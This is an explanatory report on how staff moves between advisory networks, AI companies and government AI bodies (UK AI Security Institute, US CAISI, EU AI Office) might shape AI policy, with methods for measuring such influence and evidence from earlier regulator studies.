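# Measuring whether staff who move from advisory networks into regulators change AI policy

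## What would it mean for a staff move to change AI policy?

Since 2023 several governments have set up public bodies to test advanced AI systems or enforce rules on them. Most people who understand the technology work in AI companies, universities, think tanks and research charities, so these bodies hire from there, and some of the staff later leave government again. Critics suspect that these moves shift policy in favour of whoever sent the staff. Defenders reply that government could not do the work without them. Both are claims about cause and effect, and they are hard to check because nobody can observe the policy that a different hire would have produced.

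An advisory network is a linked set of funders, think tanks, fellowship programmes and experts that advises government and supplies it with staff. The definition covers networks that want strict rules for advanced AI as well as those that want light ones. A placement is a government post taken up by someone from an advisory network, whoever pays the salary. It can be a fellowship funded by a foundation's stipend or a ministry job that a think-tank researcher takes on ordinary civil-service terms.

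An entry move takes someone into government from outside, and an exit move takes someone from government to an outside employer. Jade Leung, whom the AI Security Institute in London lists as its vice-chair, once led the governance team at OpenAI, so her arrival in government was an entry move. Moves in both directions are usually called the revolving door, which Eckstein, Granov and Shillo, writing on the CLS Blue Sky Blog in 2025, define as the movement of workers between government and the private sector. For AI, the term must also cover think tanks and foundations, which advise regulators but are not companies they supervise. The worry is what the newcomer brings along in an entry move and what the official hopes to get in an exit move.

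### What the three AI units can do

A government AI risk unit is a public body that tests advanced AI systems or sets standards for them. Three such units come up throughout the debate, and only the European one has legal power over AI companies.

The UK AI Security Institute, founded in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, is a research organisation inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It has £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. It tests leading models before and after release, informs policymakers and funds outside research. The department's founding paper, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), says the institute "is not a regulator and will not determine government regulation". It would not certify any system as safe or take responsibility for decisions to release one.

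The institute also cannot force a company to hand over a model. It relies on goodwill, and *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) describes how quickly that can fail. In September 2026 the White House asked the leading AI companies to hold new models back from the institute until US agencies had finished their own reviews. The institute regained access after 17 days.

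People with the power to make policy listen to the institute. In a ministerial statement to Parliament, *Artificial intelligence update*, Narayan (2026) cited its finding that the length of cyber tasks AI models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) records that ministers began to consider new legal duties to report AI incidents and near misses the following month, while the institute continued testing the latest models. On 30 November, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *Prime Minister Andy Burnham* (2026), the Prime Minister asked the institute to publish a letter briefing him on the growing risks. It will also publish details of new international standards, for discussion, before the next G20 meeting. A member of the institute's staff could shape any of this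 material, but only a minister or Parliament could turn it into an obligation.

The US counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the Commerce Department. It was formerly the US AI Safety Institute, and reports from November 2026 call it CAISSI after another name change. It has $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British budget, and no permanent head after two directors served briefly in 2026, as the Associated Press reported in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). The same report compares CAISI with the federal road-safety agency, which crashes cars into walls, publishes the data and then prescribes national safety standards. CAISI tests models that companies share voluntarily, but no binding standard follows. The administration seems content with that. At the launch of an executive order and an industry accord in September 2026, the vice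 president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them, as Robles reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (2026).

The EU AI Office is a regulator in the full sense. It is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive, and under the AI Act's definitions (artificialintelligenceact.eu), any reference to the Office counts as a reference to the Commission. Its more than 125 staff enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models (large models that can do many different tasks). They also prepare guidelines, codes of practice, and the implementing and delegated acts through which the Commission adds binding detail to a law. The Commission's *European AI Office* page lists these tasks.

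The Office's enforcement powers date from 2 August 2026. In *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, Christoph (2026) explains how they escalate. Officials can demand documents and, if those are not enough, evaluate the model itself, with access to its source code. They can then require the company to reduce a risk or, in the extreme case, to withdraw the model from the market. The Commission can fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. In *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, Stan (2026) notes that the powers apply to any company offering such a model in the EU, wherever it is headquartered.

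Christoph also describes a quieter route, in which a company offers commitments in a "structured dialogue" with officials, and the Commission can make those commitments binding and close the matter. Much may then depend on a conversation between the company and a few civil servants. The evaluation unit had 36 staff when the powers began, according to Stan (2026), *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, so one appointment makes up nearly 3 per cent of it. One person could plausibly make a difference in a unit that small, though its size is not evidence that anyone has.

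### How a US rule gets written

CAISI does not issue binding rules, so a staff move that changes a binding rule in the United States will usually do so at another agency, through rulemaking. In rulemaking, an agency proposes a rule, takes public comments and issues the final text.

A rule starts with a statute in which Congress gives an agency authority over some matter, sometimes with a deadline, and leaves the detail open. A team of agency lawyers, economists and technical specialists then decides what the problem is, which options to analyze and whom to consult. The agency may publish a request for information at this point. The team writes a draft, which goes to the agency's lawyers and then its political leadership for review. If the rule is significant, it then goes to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, a White House office that reviews draft rules and collects objections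 from other departments.

The agency then publishes the proposal in the Federal Register, the government's daily gazette, where the public sees the text for the first time. Anyone may comment, commonly for 30 to 60 days, and the agency collects the comments in a docket, the public file of that rulemaking. The agency has to answer the significant points, and it often changes the text. The revised version goes through review again, and the agency publishes the final rule with its reasons, normally at least 30 days before it takes effect. Opponents can still sue, and a court can strike down a rule that exceeds the statute or rests on arbitrary reasoning. The whole process, from first draft to final court ruling, can take years.

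Staff have the most freedom before a rule is proposed, when the public record is thinnest. By the time a proposal appears, someone has chosen the definitions, the thresholds and the list of alternatives, and commenters mostly argue within those choices. A junior specialist who wrote the first definition of a "covered model" may have shaped the rule more than the appointee who signed it. But the appointee can also shelve the proposal, in which case the specialist's work doesn't change policy.

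Agencies issue some rules without first publishing a proposal. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, identifies US export controls on AI computing hardware as the government effort closest to governing the most advanced AI. The Commerce Department issued those controls in October 2022 as an interim final rule that took effect within two weeks, and it accepted comments afterwards. Anyone trying to identify a particular official's influence on such a rule has no earlier public draft to compare it with.

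### Compared with whom?

Suppose that person *a* takes a post, and that *b* is whoever would otherwise have held it. Write Y(*a*) for the policy outcome with *a* in the post and Y(*b*) for the outcome with *b*. The effect of the appointment is

Y(*a*) − Y(*b*).

Y can be anything measurable, such as the model size above which a rule applies, the number of months before the rule appears, or the share of a unit's tests that deal with cyberattacks. Researchers can observe only Y(*a*), so they have to estimate the counterfactual Y(*b*), which is what would have happened had *a* not held the post.

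A before-and-after comparison does not show whether a staff move changed policy, because policy might have changed in the same month under anybody. A suggestive sequence of events does not show it either. In 2001 the US Securities and Exchange Commission dropped an inquiry into Deutsche Bank, and a few months later the agency's enforcement director took a job at the bank. No proof of a bargain has emerged, according to a Chicago Booth article on revolving-door research that recounts the case. To know whether the job prospect mattered, we would need to know what a director with no interest in working for a bank would have done with the same inquiry.

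Sometimes *b* is nobody, because the unit could not have found another qualified candidate. The post would have stayed empty, so the effect of the appointment includes all the work that would not have been done.

"Did the hire matter?" can mean three different questions, and their answers can differ widely. In an invented example, an agency is drafting a rule that makes AI companies notify it a set number of days before they release a powerful model. Anna, who comes from a network that favours strict rules, gets the drafting job, and the rule requires 30 days' notice. The runner-up came from the same network and would have written 28 days. Candidates from a network that favours light rules would have written 10 days on average.

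Anna's own effect is two days, but the effect of filling the post from the strict network instead of the light one is about 19 days, averaging Anna and the runner-up. If a study correctly found that Anna hardly mattered, a reader could still wrongly conclude that it made no difference where the agency recruited. A network with many like-minded candidates will tend to produce this combination of a small individual effect and a large network effect.

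The effect of a whole placement programme differs from the sum of its fellows' individual effects. Without the programme, some fellows would still reach government through ordinary hiring. Some posts would go to other people and some would stay empty, so certain rules would come out later or never. The programme may also affect people who never take a placement, such as students who choose AI policy because a route into it exists, or permanent officials who learn from the fellows they work with. Adding up the fellows' individual effects misses all of this. It can also badly understate the programme's effect if each fellow's most likely replacement was another fellow.

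### Four expectations

**Regulatory capture** occurs when regulation is steered towards a special interest and away from the public interest. George Stigler argued in 1971 that a body created to protect the public would end up serving the industry it regulates. Sam Peltzman later described regulation as a balance that politicians strike between interest groups and voters. Applied to staff moves, the idea predicts that officials will be lenient towards a past or future employer. They would, for example, set a threshold just above that company's models, write an exemption that fits it, accept a voluntary pledge instead of imposing a duty, or delay costly obligations. If the motive is a future job, the leniency would appear before the official leaves and would favour the company that later hires them.

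Capture does not require bribery. Ball argues that it often grows out of routine contact, especially in technical fields where the regulator knows less than the company and finds it hard not to defer. Capture can also produce strict rules, since a large company may welcome requirements that its smaller rivals cannot meet. Ball thinks technology companies have seldom lobbied for such requirements in recent decades, and worries more that other groups, including lawyers, media companies and the healthcare industry, would press a central AI regulator for rules that slow down products competing with their work.

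The **competence** view is that staff bring skill with them. Rules should then become more precise, contain fewer technical mistakes, survive more court challenges and be finished sooner. They may well be stricter too, because companies find it harder to bluff an official who has trained models. The hope of a later job can also make officials stricter. Ed deHaan, an accounting researcher quoted in the Chicago Booth article, suggests that government lawyers show their talent to future employers by winning tough settlements. Changes due to competence should affect all companies alike, rather than favour one as capture would.

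**Bureaucratic capital.** An official who has written a complicated rule knows how it works and whom to call about it. The more intricate the rule, the more an outside employer will pay for that knowledge. The expected result is more complex rules, with longer texts, more conditions and exceptions, and more matters left to case-by-case judgement, though they could be stricter or looser. These rules should also take longer to write, and exits should cluster soon after they take effect, while few outsiders understand them. This is hard to test for AI, because a rule written in good faith about a complicated technology may be complicated too.

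**Shared beliefs.** Someone who has spent five years in a network that regards loss of human control over AI as the central danger will probably still think so as a government official, even with no employer to please and no future job in mind. The same is true if the network regards premature regulation as the central danger. If these beliefs affect policy, its content should resemble what the network has published, including on points that benefit no company, and the regulator should give earlier attention to the topics the network considers urgent. The resemblance should also outlast the official's formal ties to the network. Critics of the revolving door sometimes call this cultural capture, but that label implies that the beliefs are mistaken or self-serving, which is a separate question.

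One event will often fit several of these expectations. If a unit hires from a think tank that worries about AI risk and a stricter rule follows, that fits both competence and shared beliefs. The two expectations differ on which parts of the rule become stricter. A skilled drafter with no attachment to the network should tighten the rule where the evidence of danger is strong and relax it where the evidence is weak, while a drafter who shares the network's beliefs should tighten it on the network's themes in both cases. If the network favours light rules, a drafter who shares its beliefs should instead relax the rule on its themes in both cases.

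### Influence and harm

Anna's rule is two days longer than the runner-up's would have been, and 20 days longer than the average from the light-rules network. These differences measure influence. No study of staff moves can determine whether 30 days protects the public or merely delays useful products without an independent standard for a good rule. To find capture, a study must therefore show both that the move changed the policy and that the change served a special interest at the public's expense. Much influence would not meet the second condition. For example, an engineer who notices that a draft rule would ban a harmless research tool, and gets the draft changed, has influenced policy in the way governments hire engineers to do. Ball is wary of giving any single AI regulator much power, but accepts that interest groups have a legitimate right to argue for what they want.

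If a government hires no outsiders, it avoids influence from their former employers, but it may write rules about systems its staff do not understand. Thomas Wollmann, an economist who co-wrote a study finding favouritism among US patent examiners, generally supports slowing the revolving door, but he told Chicago Booth that if government looks for legal expertise only in its own ranks, "you're not going to have a large pool to draw from."

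## Who moves from advisory networks into AI policy posts?

Specialists reach AI policy posts in Washington by several routes, which differ in who pays the specialist and how easily an outsider can trace the move. Fellows are the easiest to trace. A foundation or nonprofit pays a fellow to work for a year or two in a congressional office, federal agency or think tank, and the programme usually publishes the names of the fellow and the host.

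Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970, a university, state government or eligible nonprofit can lend an employee to a federal agency for up to two years, with the option of two more, and the two employers agree on how to split the salary. According to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*, nonprofits can also use the Act to pay fellows in Congress. But the Act mainly concerns executive agencies, and congressional offices host privately paid fellows under House and Senate rules.

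Direct hires apply for an ordinary government job and draw a government salary, so their ties to a network may show only in their CVs. Analysts at Brookings, a Washington think tank, found that agencies posted about a quarter of their AI-specific job listings in 2024 or later. Many of the people the agencies hired were still on probation, and therefore easy to fire, when mass dismissals began in February 2025. Anyone studying departures from that year has to separate people companies lured away from people the government had just dismissed.

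Presidents or ministers choose political appointees. Some come straight from industry, but an appointee may already work in government. DiMolfetta (2026), in *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*, reports that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, took over the White House's AI portfolio in October 2026. He leads a task force that has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities. A list of people who entered government to work on AI policy would miss him because he was already there.

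### The Horizon Institute for Public Service

Horizon, a Washington nonprofit, trains specialists in AI and biotechnology and places them with policymakers. Its co-founder and director, Remco Zwetsloot, traces the idea to 2019 in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023). He was then recruiting for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank at Georgetown University, and kept meeting people who knew the technology but had never worked in policy. They were risky to hire, and he knew of few programmes that could train them.

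Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker since renamed Coefficient Giving, paid for the trial run. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife. In January 2022 it recommended $2,869,940 for the first class and filed the grant under both biosecurity and risks from advanced AI. The money went to fellows, some of their host organisations and the programme's running costs. Horizon then became a separate nonprofit and spent $2.66 million in its first year.

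Horizon's later income is harder to attribute. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, which draws on US tax filings, lists about $30.1 million in grants between 2022 and 2024. Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and his wife, gave $11.8 million. Another $17.7 million, or 59 per cent, came through donor-advised funds, which are accounts at large charities. The donor recommends where the money goes, but the filing names the charity. Open Philanthropy's political arm gave a further $100,000, which brings the share from the couple's organisations to at least 40 per cent of the total. If they also supplied all the donor-advised money, the share would be 98 per cent.

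The Horizon Institute for Public Service selects fellows through written questions, interviews and paid work tests, according to its call for applicants, *2026 Horizon Fellowship*. Fellows then take about ten weeks of part-time, mostly online training in how policymaking works. Fellows and host offices interview each other, and Horizon pays the salary if both agree to the placement. This lets offices pick fellows who already share their views. In 2023 most fellows earned $105,000 and recent graduates $70,000. By the 2026 round, pay ranged from $78,000 to more than $190,000 and the programme was open to senior candidates, according to a notice at Rutgers.

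The Horizon fellowship has grown quickly. Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on giving, put the number of fellows at more than 50 in its evaluation, *Horizon Institute for Public Service*. The call for the 2027 class, in Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026), mentions more than 100 fellows and alumni. The Examiner reports that by late 2025 Horizon had placed nine fellows with Republican offices in Congress and six with Democratic ones. Others went to the Defense and Commerce departments, the White House, and think tanks ranging from RAND to the conservative Heritage Foundation.

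Nearly all fellows stay in the field after they finish. Founders Pledge reported that every fellow who had finished was still in policy or public service. Horizon also claimed 100 per cent in its 2025 call, but counted graduate study as staying, and it gave a figure of over 90 per cent in its 2026 call. Policy jobs can include think tank posts, so the share still in government may be lower.

These figures are weak evidence of what the fellowship itself changed, because Horizon looks for people who want public careers. Zwetsloot told the Chronicle that he selects those willing to live on public-sector pay in the long run. All the fellows Founders Pledge interviewed felt the programme had influenced their decision to enter public service. This is some evidence of an effect, but it comes from several beneficiaries talking to a possible funder.

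### The dispute over Open Philanthropy

In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Lazzaro (2023), summarising the story in Fortune's *Eye on AI* newsletter, called this influence covert and stressed the funder's ties to OpenAI and Anthropic. Open Philanthropy had committed $30 million to OpenAI in 2017. However, it had also named all 15 fellows of the 2022 class on its website, with their hosts and previous jobs, which makes "covert" hard to justify.

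Critics said the fellows would steer Washington's attention towards remote catastrophes and away from harms that AI was already causing, which is a claim about shared beliefs. Critics also said the fellows would go easy on companies close to their funder, which is a claim about capture.

Zwetsloot answered that Open Philanthropy had been hands-off from the start and that Horizon takes no policy positions. Fellows and hosts decide what to work on, and Horizon refuses money from donors who want to influence specific policy outcomes. Asked about fellows who came from AI companies, he said some former employees are quite critical of those companies. Founders Pledge adds that under 1 per cent of new AI PhDs go into government, and argues that more expertise in government would guard against too much regulation as well as too little.

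If Zwetsloot is right that nobody tells the fellows what to write, that answers the charge of capture better than the charge about priorities, because shared beliefs could affect policy without instructions. Critics had shown who paid the fellows, but they had not shown that any policy turned out differently as a result.

In 2025 the argument turned to particular policies. The Examiner found that one fellow had supported export controls on advanced chips while at the House Foreign Affairs Committee, and that another had researched them at the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that administers them. Both received offers to stay in government. Senator Jim Banks, a Republican who hosted a Horizon fellow, introduced a bill to give American buyers priority for the best chips. His office did not respond when the Examiner asked whether the fellow had helped shape it.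 National security hawks also want such controls, so Banks might well have introduced the bill without the fellow.

Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, told the Examiner that the AI industry was inserting its own staff into Congress, which he called a conflict of interest. That description does not fit Horizon's 2022 class well. Of its five fellows in government, one came from Nvidia, the AI chipmaker. The others came from a Stanford master's programme, a start-up accelerator, a national laboratory and a nonprofit that works on nuclear threat reduction. A source close to Horizon told the Examiner that fellows disagree about export controls, and some have published essays against heavy regulation of AI.

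Horizon's links to effective altruism have since become a political liability. Followers of this movement look for ways to do the most good with their money and careers, and many consider advanced AI a threat to human survival. In September 2026, Trump administration officials attacked the movement in unison. Forlini (2026), in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, quotes a Department of War post calling for "Americanism, not effective altruism". She notes that many effective altruists work at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, so a person can belong to a network where many fear advanced AI while working for a company that builds it.

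### Investors, company staff and departing officials

People from industry and from think tanks that favour light regulation have also entered government, often in more senior posts than a fellow would get. The Revolving Door Project, a campaigning group that scrutinises the executive branch, lists many of them in *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026). As the title suggests, the group thinks these ties are bad for the public.

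David Sacks, a venture capitalist with extensive investments in AI and cryptocurrency, has steered White House AI policy to the benefit of industry, according to the Revolving Door Project. *Top US Federal AI Officials*, from the trade publication ExecutiveGov, cites Politico in crediting him with writing most of the December 2025 executive order limiting states' power to regulate AI. If that is right, he shaped a policy text more directly than any Horizon fellow has been shown to. But another adviser might have written much the same order, because the administration wanted light regulation anyway. In a less prominent move, Jeremy Walsh became the first AI chief at the Food and Drug Administration after more than ten years as a technologist at Booz Allen, a large government contractor, according to ExecutiveGov.

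Dean Ball, who warns against a powerful central AI regulator in his paper on private governance, joined the White House in 2025 from the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre at George Mason University. He was the main drafter of the administration's AI Action Plan. The Revolving Door Project now lists him as head of strategic futures at OpenAI and a fellow of the Foundation for American Innovation, a pro-technology think tank. Ball published so much before taking the White House post that a researcher could compare the plan with his earlier proposals clause by clause. To test for capture, the researcher would look for provisions that favoured OpenAI over its rivals.

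The group has also targeted Democrats. *Tracking the Revolving Door Between AI and Former Biden Officials* (Beaty, 2026) follows officials who left the Biden administration. *What the AI Industry Gains from Hiring Former Biden Officials* (Dardari, 2026) argues that companies use such hires to win lax regulation and lucrative contracts. That motive is plausible, but a company may also hire a former official to understand rules it expects to have to follow.

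These trackers are useful for finding cases, but not for calculating what share of officials join AI companies, because the groups that run them have no reason to list an official who left government to teach. The ties they list also vary widely. The Revolving Door Project files Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state, under headings that include industry affiliation and government experience. *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (Clarke, 2026) includes Google's co-founder Sergey Brin, with no heading for government experience. *Elites Influencing Democrats on AI Policy* (Clarke, 2026) covers Jay Carney, Barack Obama's former press secretary, who later worked for Amazon and is now at the investment firm SV Angel. Carney left the White House in 2014, years before anyone there was drafting rules for advanced AI.

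Companies can be heard in government without placing staff there. In *What Congress Actually Needs to Do About AI*, Moran (2026) writes that six large technology companies employ one lobbyist for every 1.5 members of Congress, or more than 350 people. Horizon had placed 15 fellows in Congress by late 2025, though fellows work inside the office while lobbyists have to ask for a meeting. Moran, who writes for the Revolving Door Project, wants Congress to rebuild the Office of Technology Assessment, its own technical advisory body, which it closed in 1995. Zwetsloot takes a similar position. He told the Chronicle that fellowships are not a long-term solution and that government needs permanent in-house expertise.

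### Where chief AI officers go next

A study of where people go after leaving a job is more informative if it starts from everyone who held that job than if it lists notable cases. Brookings' *Where do chief AI officers go after federal service?* (October 2026) took this approach with 27 former chief AI officers and found that the post mostly reinforced their existing careers rather than redirecting them.

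This is unsurprising given how agencies filled the job. Axios (2024) reported that the Biden administration required every agency to name a chief AI officer by May 2024 and allowed it to pick an existing executive. A chief information officer who takes on the second title for a year will probably continue as chief information officer afterwards. Many chief AI officers kept the role through the change of president, including those at Agriculture, Commerce and Veterans Affairs, according to FedScoop. Turnover was fast elsewhere. The health department's acting officer, who was a Yale undergraduate when appointed, soon left the role.

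The finding is some evidence against the idea that federal AI posts routinely turn civil servants into industry recruits. It cannot rule out influence from a career that was in industry all along, because returning to a consultancy also reinforces an existing career. With 27 people, a single move changes any percentage by almost four points. Chief AI officers promote and oversee their own agency's use of AI, and few write rules for the companies that build it, so their careers may be a poor guide to those of regulators.

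### London and Brussels

The public record on the British and European units is much thinner and mostly covers senior people. Several moved to the AI Security Institute from industry, including Jade Leung from OpenAI and Geoffrey Irving, who became its chief scientist, from Google DeepMind. Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, chaired the taskforce that grew into the institute. Three well-known people are too few to establish where the rest of the institute's staff came from.

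In Brussels, the documented link is the EU Tech Policy Fellowship, a seven-month course that helps people start careers in technology policy. Open Philanthropy recommended $461,069 for two cohorts of the fellowship and for the general costs of Training for Good, which runs it. The grant is evidence that Open Philanthropy wanted to supply European policymakers with staff. A researcher would have to trace the graduates one by one to find out whether any joined the EU AI Office.

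### Building a dataset of placements

A usable dataset would have one row for each person in each post, with the dates, the government body, the person's actual tasks, who paid the salary, and the employers before and after. No single source has all of this.

Senior US officials file public ethics disclosures that list their investments, outside positions and recent employers. Junior officials mostly file confidentially or not at all. Personnel records give grades and start dates but may not include fellows on an outside payroll. LinkedIn and similar professional profiles cover junior people well, but people write their own and can leave things out. Since the attacks of September 2026, officials with ties to effective altruism have had a reason to omit them. Grant databases list who paid for a programme, but they can be incomplete. For example, the Chronicle names the Lonsdale Family Philanthropic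 Fund as a Horizon supporter, but Grantable's list has no entry under that name. A researcher should confirm each tie in at least two sources and save a dated copy of each source.

Researchers must also decide which ties make someone a member of a network. A salary paid by the network while the person is in government is a strong tie, and so is a recent job at one of its organisations. A job at a think tank that once received a grant from the network is a weaker tie, and a shared recruitment channel is weaker still. For example, an effective altruism website advertised the *2026 Horizon Fellowship*, but someone who found it there need not hold the movement's beliefs.

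Defining a network by chains of grants can make it too broad to be useful. According to Impala's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, Horizon has given money to TechCongress and the American Association for the Advancement of Science, which run their own fellowships. If a grant were enough for membership, every science fellow the association sends to Washington would belong to Open Philanthropy's network, including those who work on fisheries.

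The 2022 class shows how much depends on the definition.

| Who counts | Number |
|---|---|
| Everyone in the class | 15 |
| Fellows working on AI | 10 |
| Fellows in Congress or a federal agency, on any subject | 5 |
| AI fellows in Congress or a federal agency | 3 |
| AI fellows in a federal agency | 1 |
| AI fellows in government who had worked at an institute devoted to extreme risks | 0 |

Ten of the 15 worked at think tanks rather than in government. Lisa Einstein was the only AI fellow in an agency. She worked at the federal cybersecurity agency, which made her its first chief AI officer in 2024. Two AI fellows had earlier worked at institutes that study extreme risks, but both went to think tanks. Max Katz, the fellow from Nvidia, joined a senator's office. He is both an Open Philanthropy placement and someone from the AI industry, so adding the counts of those two groups would include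 him twice.

A loose definition also distorts any later estimate of influence. Suppose that an agency has 100 drafters, 10 of whom really belong to a network, and that members write notice periods 18 days longer than everyone else. A broad definition catches all 10 but wrongly labels 20 others as members. If Δ is the true difference, a comparison of labelled and unlabelled drafters will on average give

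Δ × [P(member | labelled) − P(member | not labelled)].

The vertical bar means "given that", so the first term is the share of labelled drafters who really are members. That share is 10 out of 30, and none of the unlabelled drafters are members, so the estimated difference is 6 days instead of 18. Now suppose that a narrow definition labels only five drafters, all of them members. The other five members are among the 95 unlabelled drafters, and the estimated difference is about 17 days. The narrow definition gets the size of the effect nearly right, but an estimate based on five people will be imprecise. It makes sense to record the strength of each tie and run the analysis with both definitions.

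Missing people cause a different problem, because the records omit some groups more than others. Ethics disclosures and press coverage cover senior officials more fully and miss many of the junior specialists who do the drafting. Some never appear on a fellowship list either. The La Follette School's *Apply by 6/21 for Horizon’s AI policy Career Accelerator* (2026) advertises a program that offers funding and connections to people moving into AI policy and refers them to hiring managers. If a participant then gets an ordinary civil service job, the personnel file will show a direct hire with no outside payer. A study that relies on such files would put that person in the comparison group, among the staff with no ties to the network.

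## Do officials' earlier careers change the rules they make?

Most of the evidence on entry moves comes from broadcasting and finance, where researchers can compare officials' CVs with decades of votes and reforms. Early researchers chose the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates US broadcasting, because its commissioners vote as individuals. Gormley (1979) found that commissioners who had worked in broadcasting were more likely than the others to favour the industry. Cohen (1986) also studied the FCC, but found that commissioners' backgrounds did little to explain their votes.

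Gormley looked at where commissioners came from, while Cohen also looked at where they went afterwards and how their votes shifted in office. A former broadcaster who sides with broadcasters may feel loyal to old colleagues or may hope to rejoin them, and Gormley's comparison cannot separate these motives. Cohen found that commissioners who went on to work in the industry supported it about 11 per cent more in their last year in office, according to *The revolving door for political elites* (Wirsching, 2018).

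Suppose that coming from industry raises the share of pro-industry votes by E, that leaving for industry raises it by X, and that the two effects simply add up. A researcher who ignores later jobs will then measure

E + X × [P(leaves for industry | came from it) − P(leaves for industry | did not come from it)].

*Between Boardrooms and the Beltway* (Duchin and Wang, 2024) traces the careers of people who headed US federal agencies. Its averages imply that about 70 per cent of those who had worked in the private sector returned to it, while 52 per cent of the others moved there for the first time. If FCC commissioners moved at the same rates, the bracket would be about 0.18. With an X of 10 percentage points, ignoring later jobs would then add only about 2 points to the apparent effect of background. So later jobs could explain Gormley's whole result only if X was very large, or if FCC commissioners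 returned to industry much more reliably than these agency heads. The result could also be due to chance, because the FCC had seven seats at the time and a few unusual commissioners could create a difference or hide one.

Makkai and Braithwaite (1992), in *In and Out of the Revolving Door*, separated past jobs from hoped-for jobs among Australian nursing home inspectors. Inspectors who had been senior managers in the industry tended to have less tough attitudes to enforcement. Inspectors who hoped for an industry job were more likely to identify with the industry and to sympathise with firms that struggled to meet the standards, but past jobs predicted neither. These findings concern attitudes, and inspectors with softer attitudes to enforcement may still report every fault.

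NewsLab, a site about journalism research, describes a later study of the FCC that looked at what commissioners talked about instead of how they voted. The researchers sorted 7,530 documents from commissioners, dated 1994 to 2017, into 24 topics. Both party and ties to industry affected which topics the commissioners discussed. A commissioner might therefore shift the agency's agenda without casting an unusual vote. But the researchers counted moves into and out of the agency together, so the study cannot settle the disagreement between Gormley and Cohen.

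Researchers have paid less attention to how quickly regulators make decisions than to what they decide. Katic (2015), in *Antecedents and Consequences of the Revolving Door*, examined how quickly the US Department of Agriculture approved genetically modified seeds between 1995 and 2010. Companies did better when one of their past or future employees was a key regulator there, and the advantage disappeared once that person left the department. Companies with poor records at the department were more likely to have such ties, so it is unlikely that the connected companies were just better at winning approvals. However, a company with a poor record may also improve without such ties.

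### Bankers in charge of central banks

Central bank governors are a good test of whether background matters, because many come from banks and many from elsewhere. Mishra and Reshef collected the CVs of governors who served between 1970 and 2011. According to Wirsching, they compared these careers with financial regulation in 74 countries from 1973 to 2005 and found that governors from finance deregulated three times more over their tenure than other governors.

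Mishra and Reshef also looked at governors who had worked at the International Monetary Fund, the United Nations or the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks. The direction of regulatory change differed among these backgrounds. Governors do not regulate these institutions, so a wish to help a former employer is a poor explanation for the differences. More plausibly, staff pick up different views of markets at different institutions, or people with different views choose different institutions.

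Wirsching repeated the exercise for 32 OECD countries between 1973 and 2005, counting only democratic periods, and added finance ministers. The dataset has 165 governors, of whom 49 had worked in finance, and 392 ministers. The outcome is an index of financial deregulation from 0 to 1, which covers matters such as interest-rate controls, barriers to opening a bank, state ownership and access to the stock market. In simplified form, the model is

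Reform(c, t) = β × Finance(c, t) + γ × Index(c, t − 1) + controls + country effect(c) + year effect(t) + error.

Reform is the change in country *c*'s index in year *t*, and Finance equals 1 if the governor has worked in finance. The country effect removes lasting differences between countries, and the year effect removes worldwide trends. The equation includes last year's index because a country that has already deregulated nearly everything has little left to deregulate. The coefficient β is the extra reform per year under a governor from finance.

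Wirsching estimates β at 0.013. Countries whose governors had no finance background moved by about 0.0157 a year, so reform was about 83 per cent faster under the former financiers. Wirsching also writes that such governors can raise deregulation "by about five times" during their time in office, which sounds much larger but comes from the same estimate:

6.2 years × 0.013 ÷ 0.0157 ≈ 5.1.

This calculation divides the extra reform over an average tenure by one year of ordinary reform. A governor from finance therefore adds about five ordinary years' worth of deregulation in six years, but the total is only 83 per cent higher than another governor's over the same period. Wirsching refers to Mishra and Reshef for a similar calculation, so their "three times more" may also use a single year as its base.

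The estimate is fragile. It is significant only at the 10 per cent level, meaning chance alone would produce a result this strong up to one time in ten. When two governors served in the same year, Wirsching assigned the year to the one who served longer. Assigning it to the first governor instead weakens the result, which in some versions is no longer significant even at 10 per cent.

Wirsching also tested whether governors' backgrounds predicted reform up to five years later and found no relationship. If former bankers were pushing deregulation through, some of it should show up in the second or third year, because reforms take time and the average governor stays for six years. A burst of reform that coincides with the governor's presence and then fades would also be consistent with a government having already decided to deregulate and picked a banker to do it. Wirsching does not claim that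 the relationship is causal.

Finance ministers who had worked in finance did not deregulate more than other ministers. Wirsching suggests this is because ministers usually spend years in public life before taking the job, while central banks often recruit governors directly from the private sector. Norman Lamont, for example, left the bank NM Rothschild more than ten years before he became the British finance minister in 1990. An accounting study by Sara Toynbee similarly found that regulators' favouritism towards a former employer fades over time, according to McCombs School of Business' *When Regulators Hire Industry Experts, Does That Sharpen Oversight — or Soften It?*

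One of Wirsching's control variables, whether a governor had a graduate degree from a leading US university, was associated with 0.029 points of extra deregulation a year, more than twice the estimate for finance experience. Earlier researchers had linked these universities to conservative economic views, which would suggest that the governors' ideas explain the association. But the estimate shrank substantially when Wirsching widened the group to all US universities or added British ones, so the result depends heavily on which universities are included.

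### Heads of US agencies

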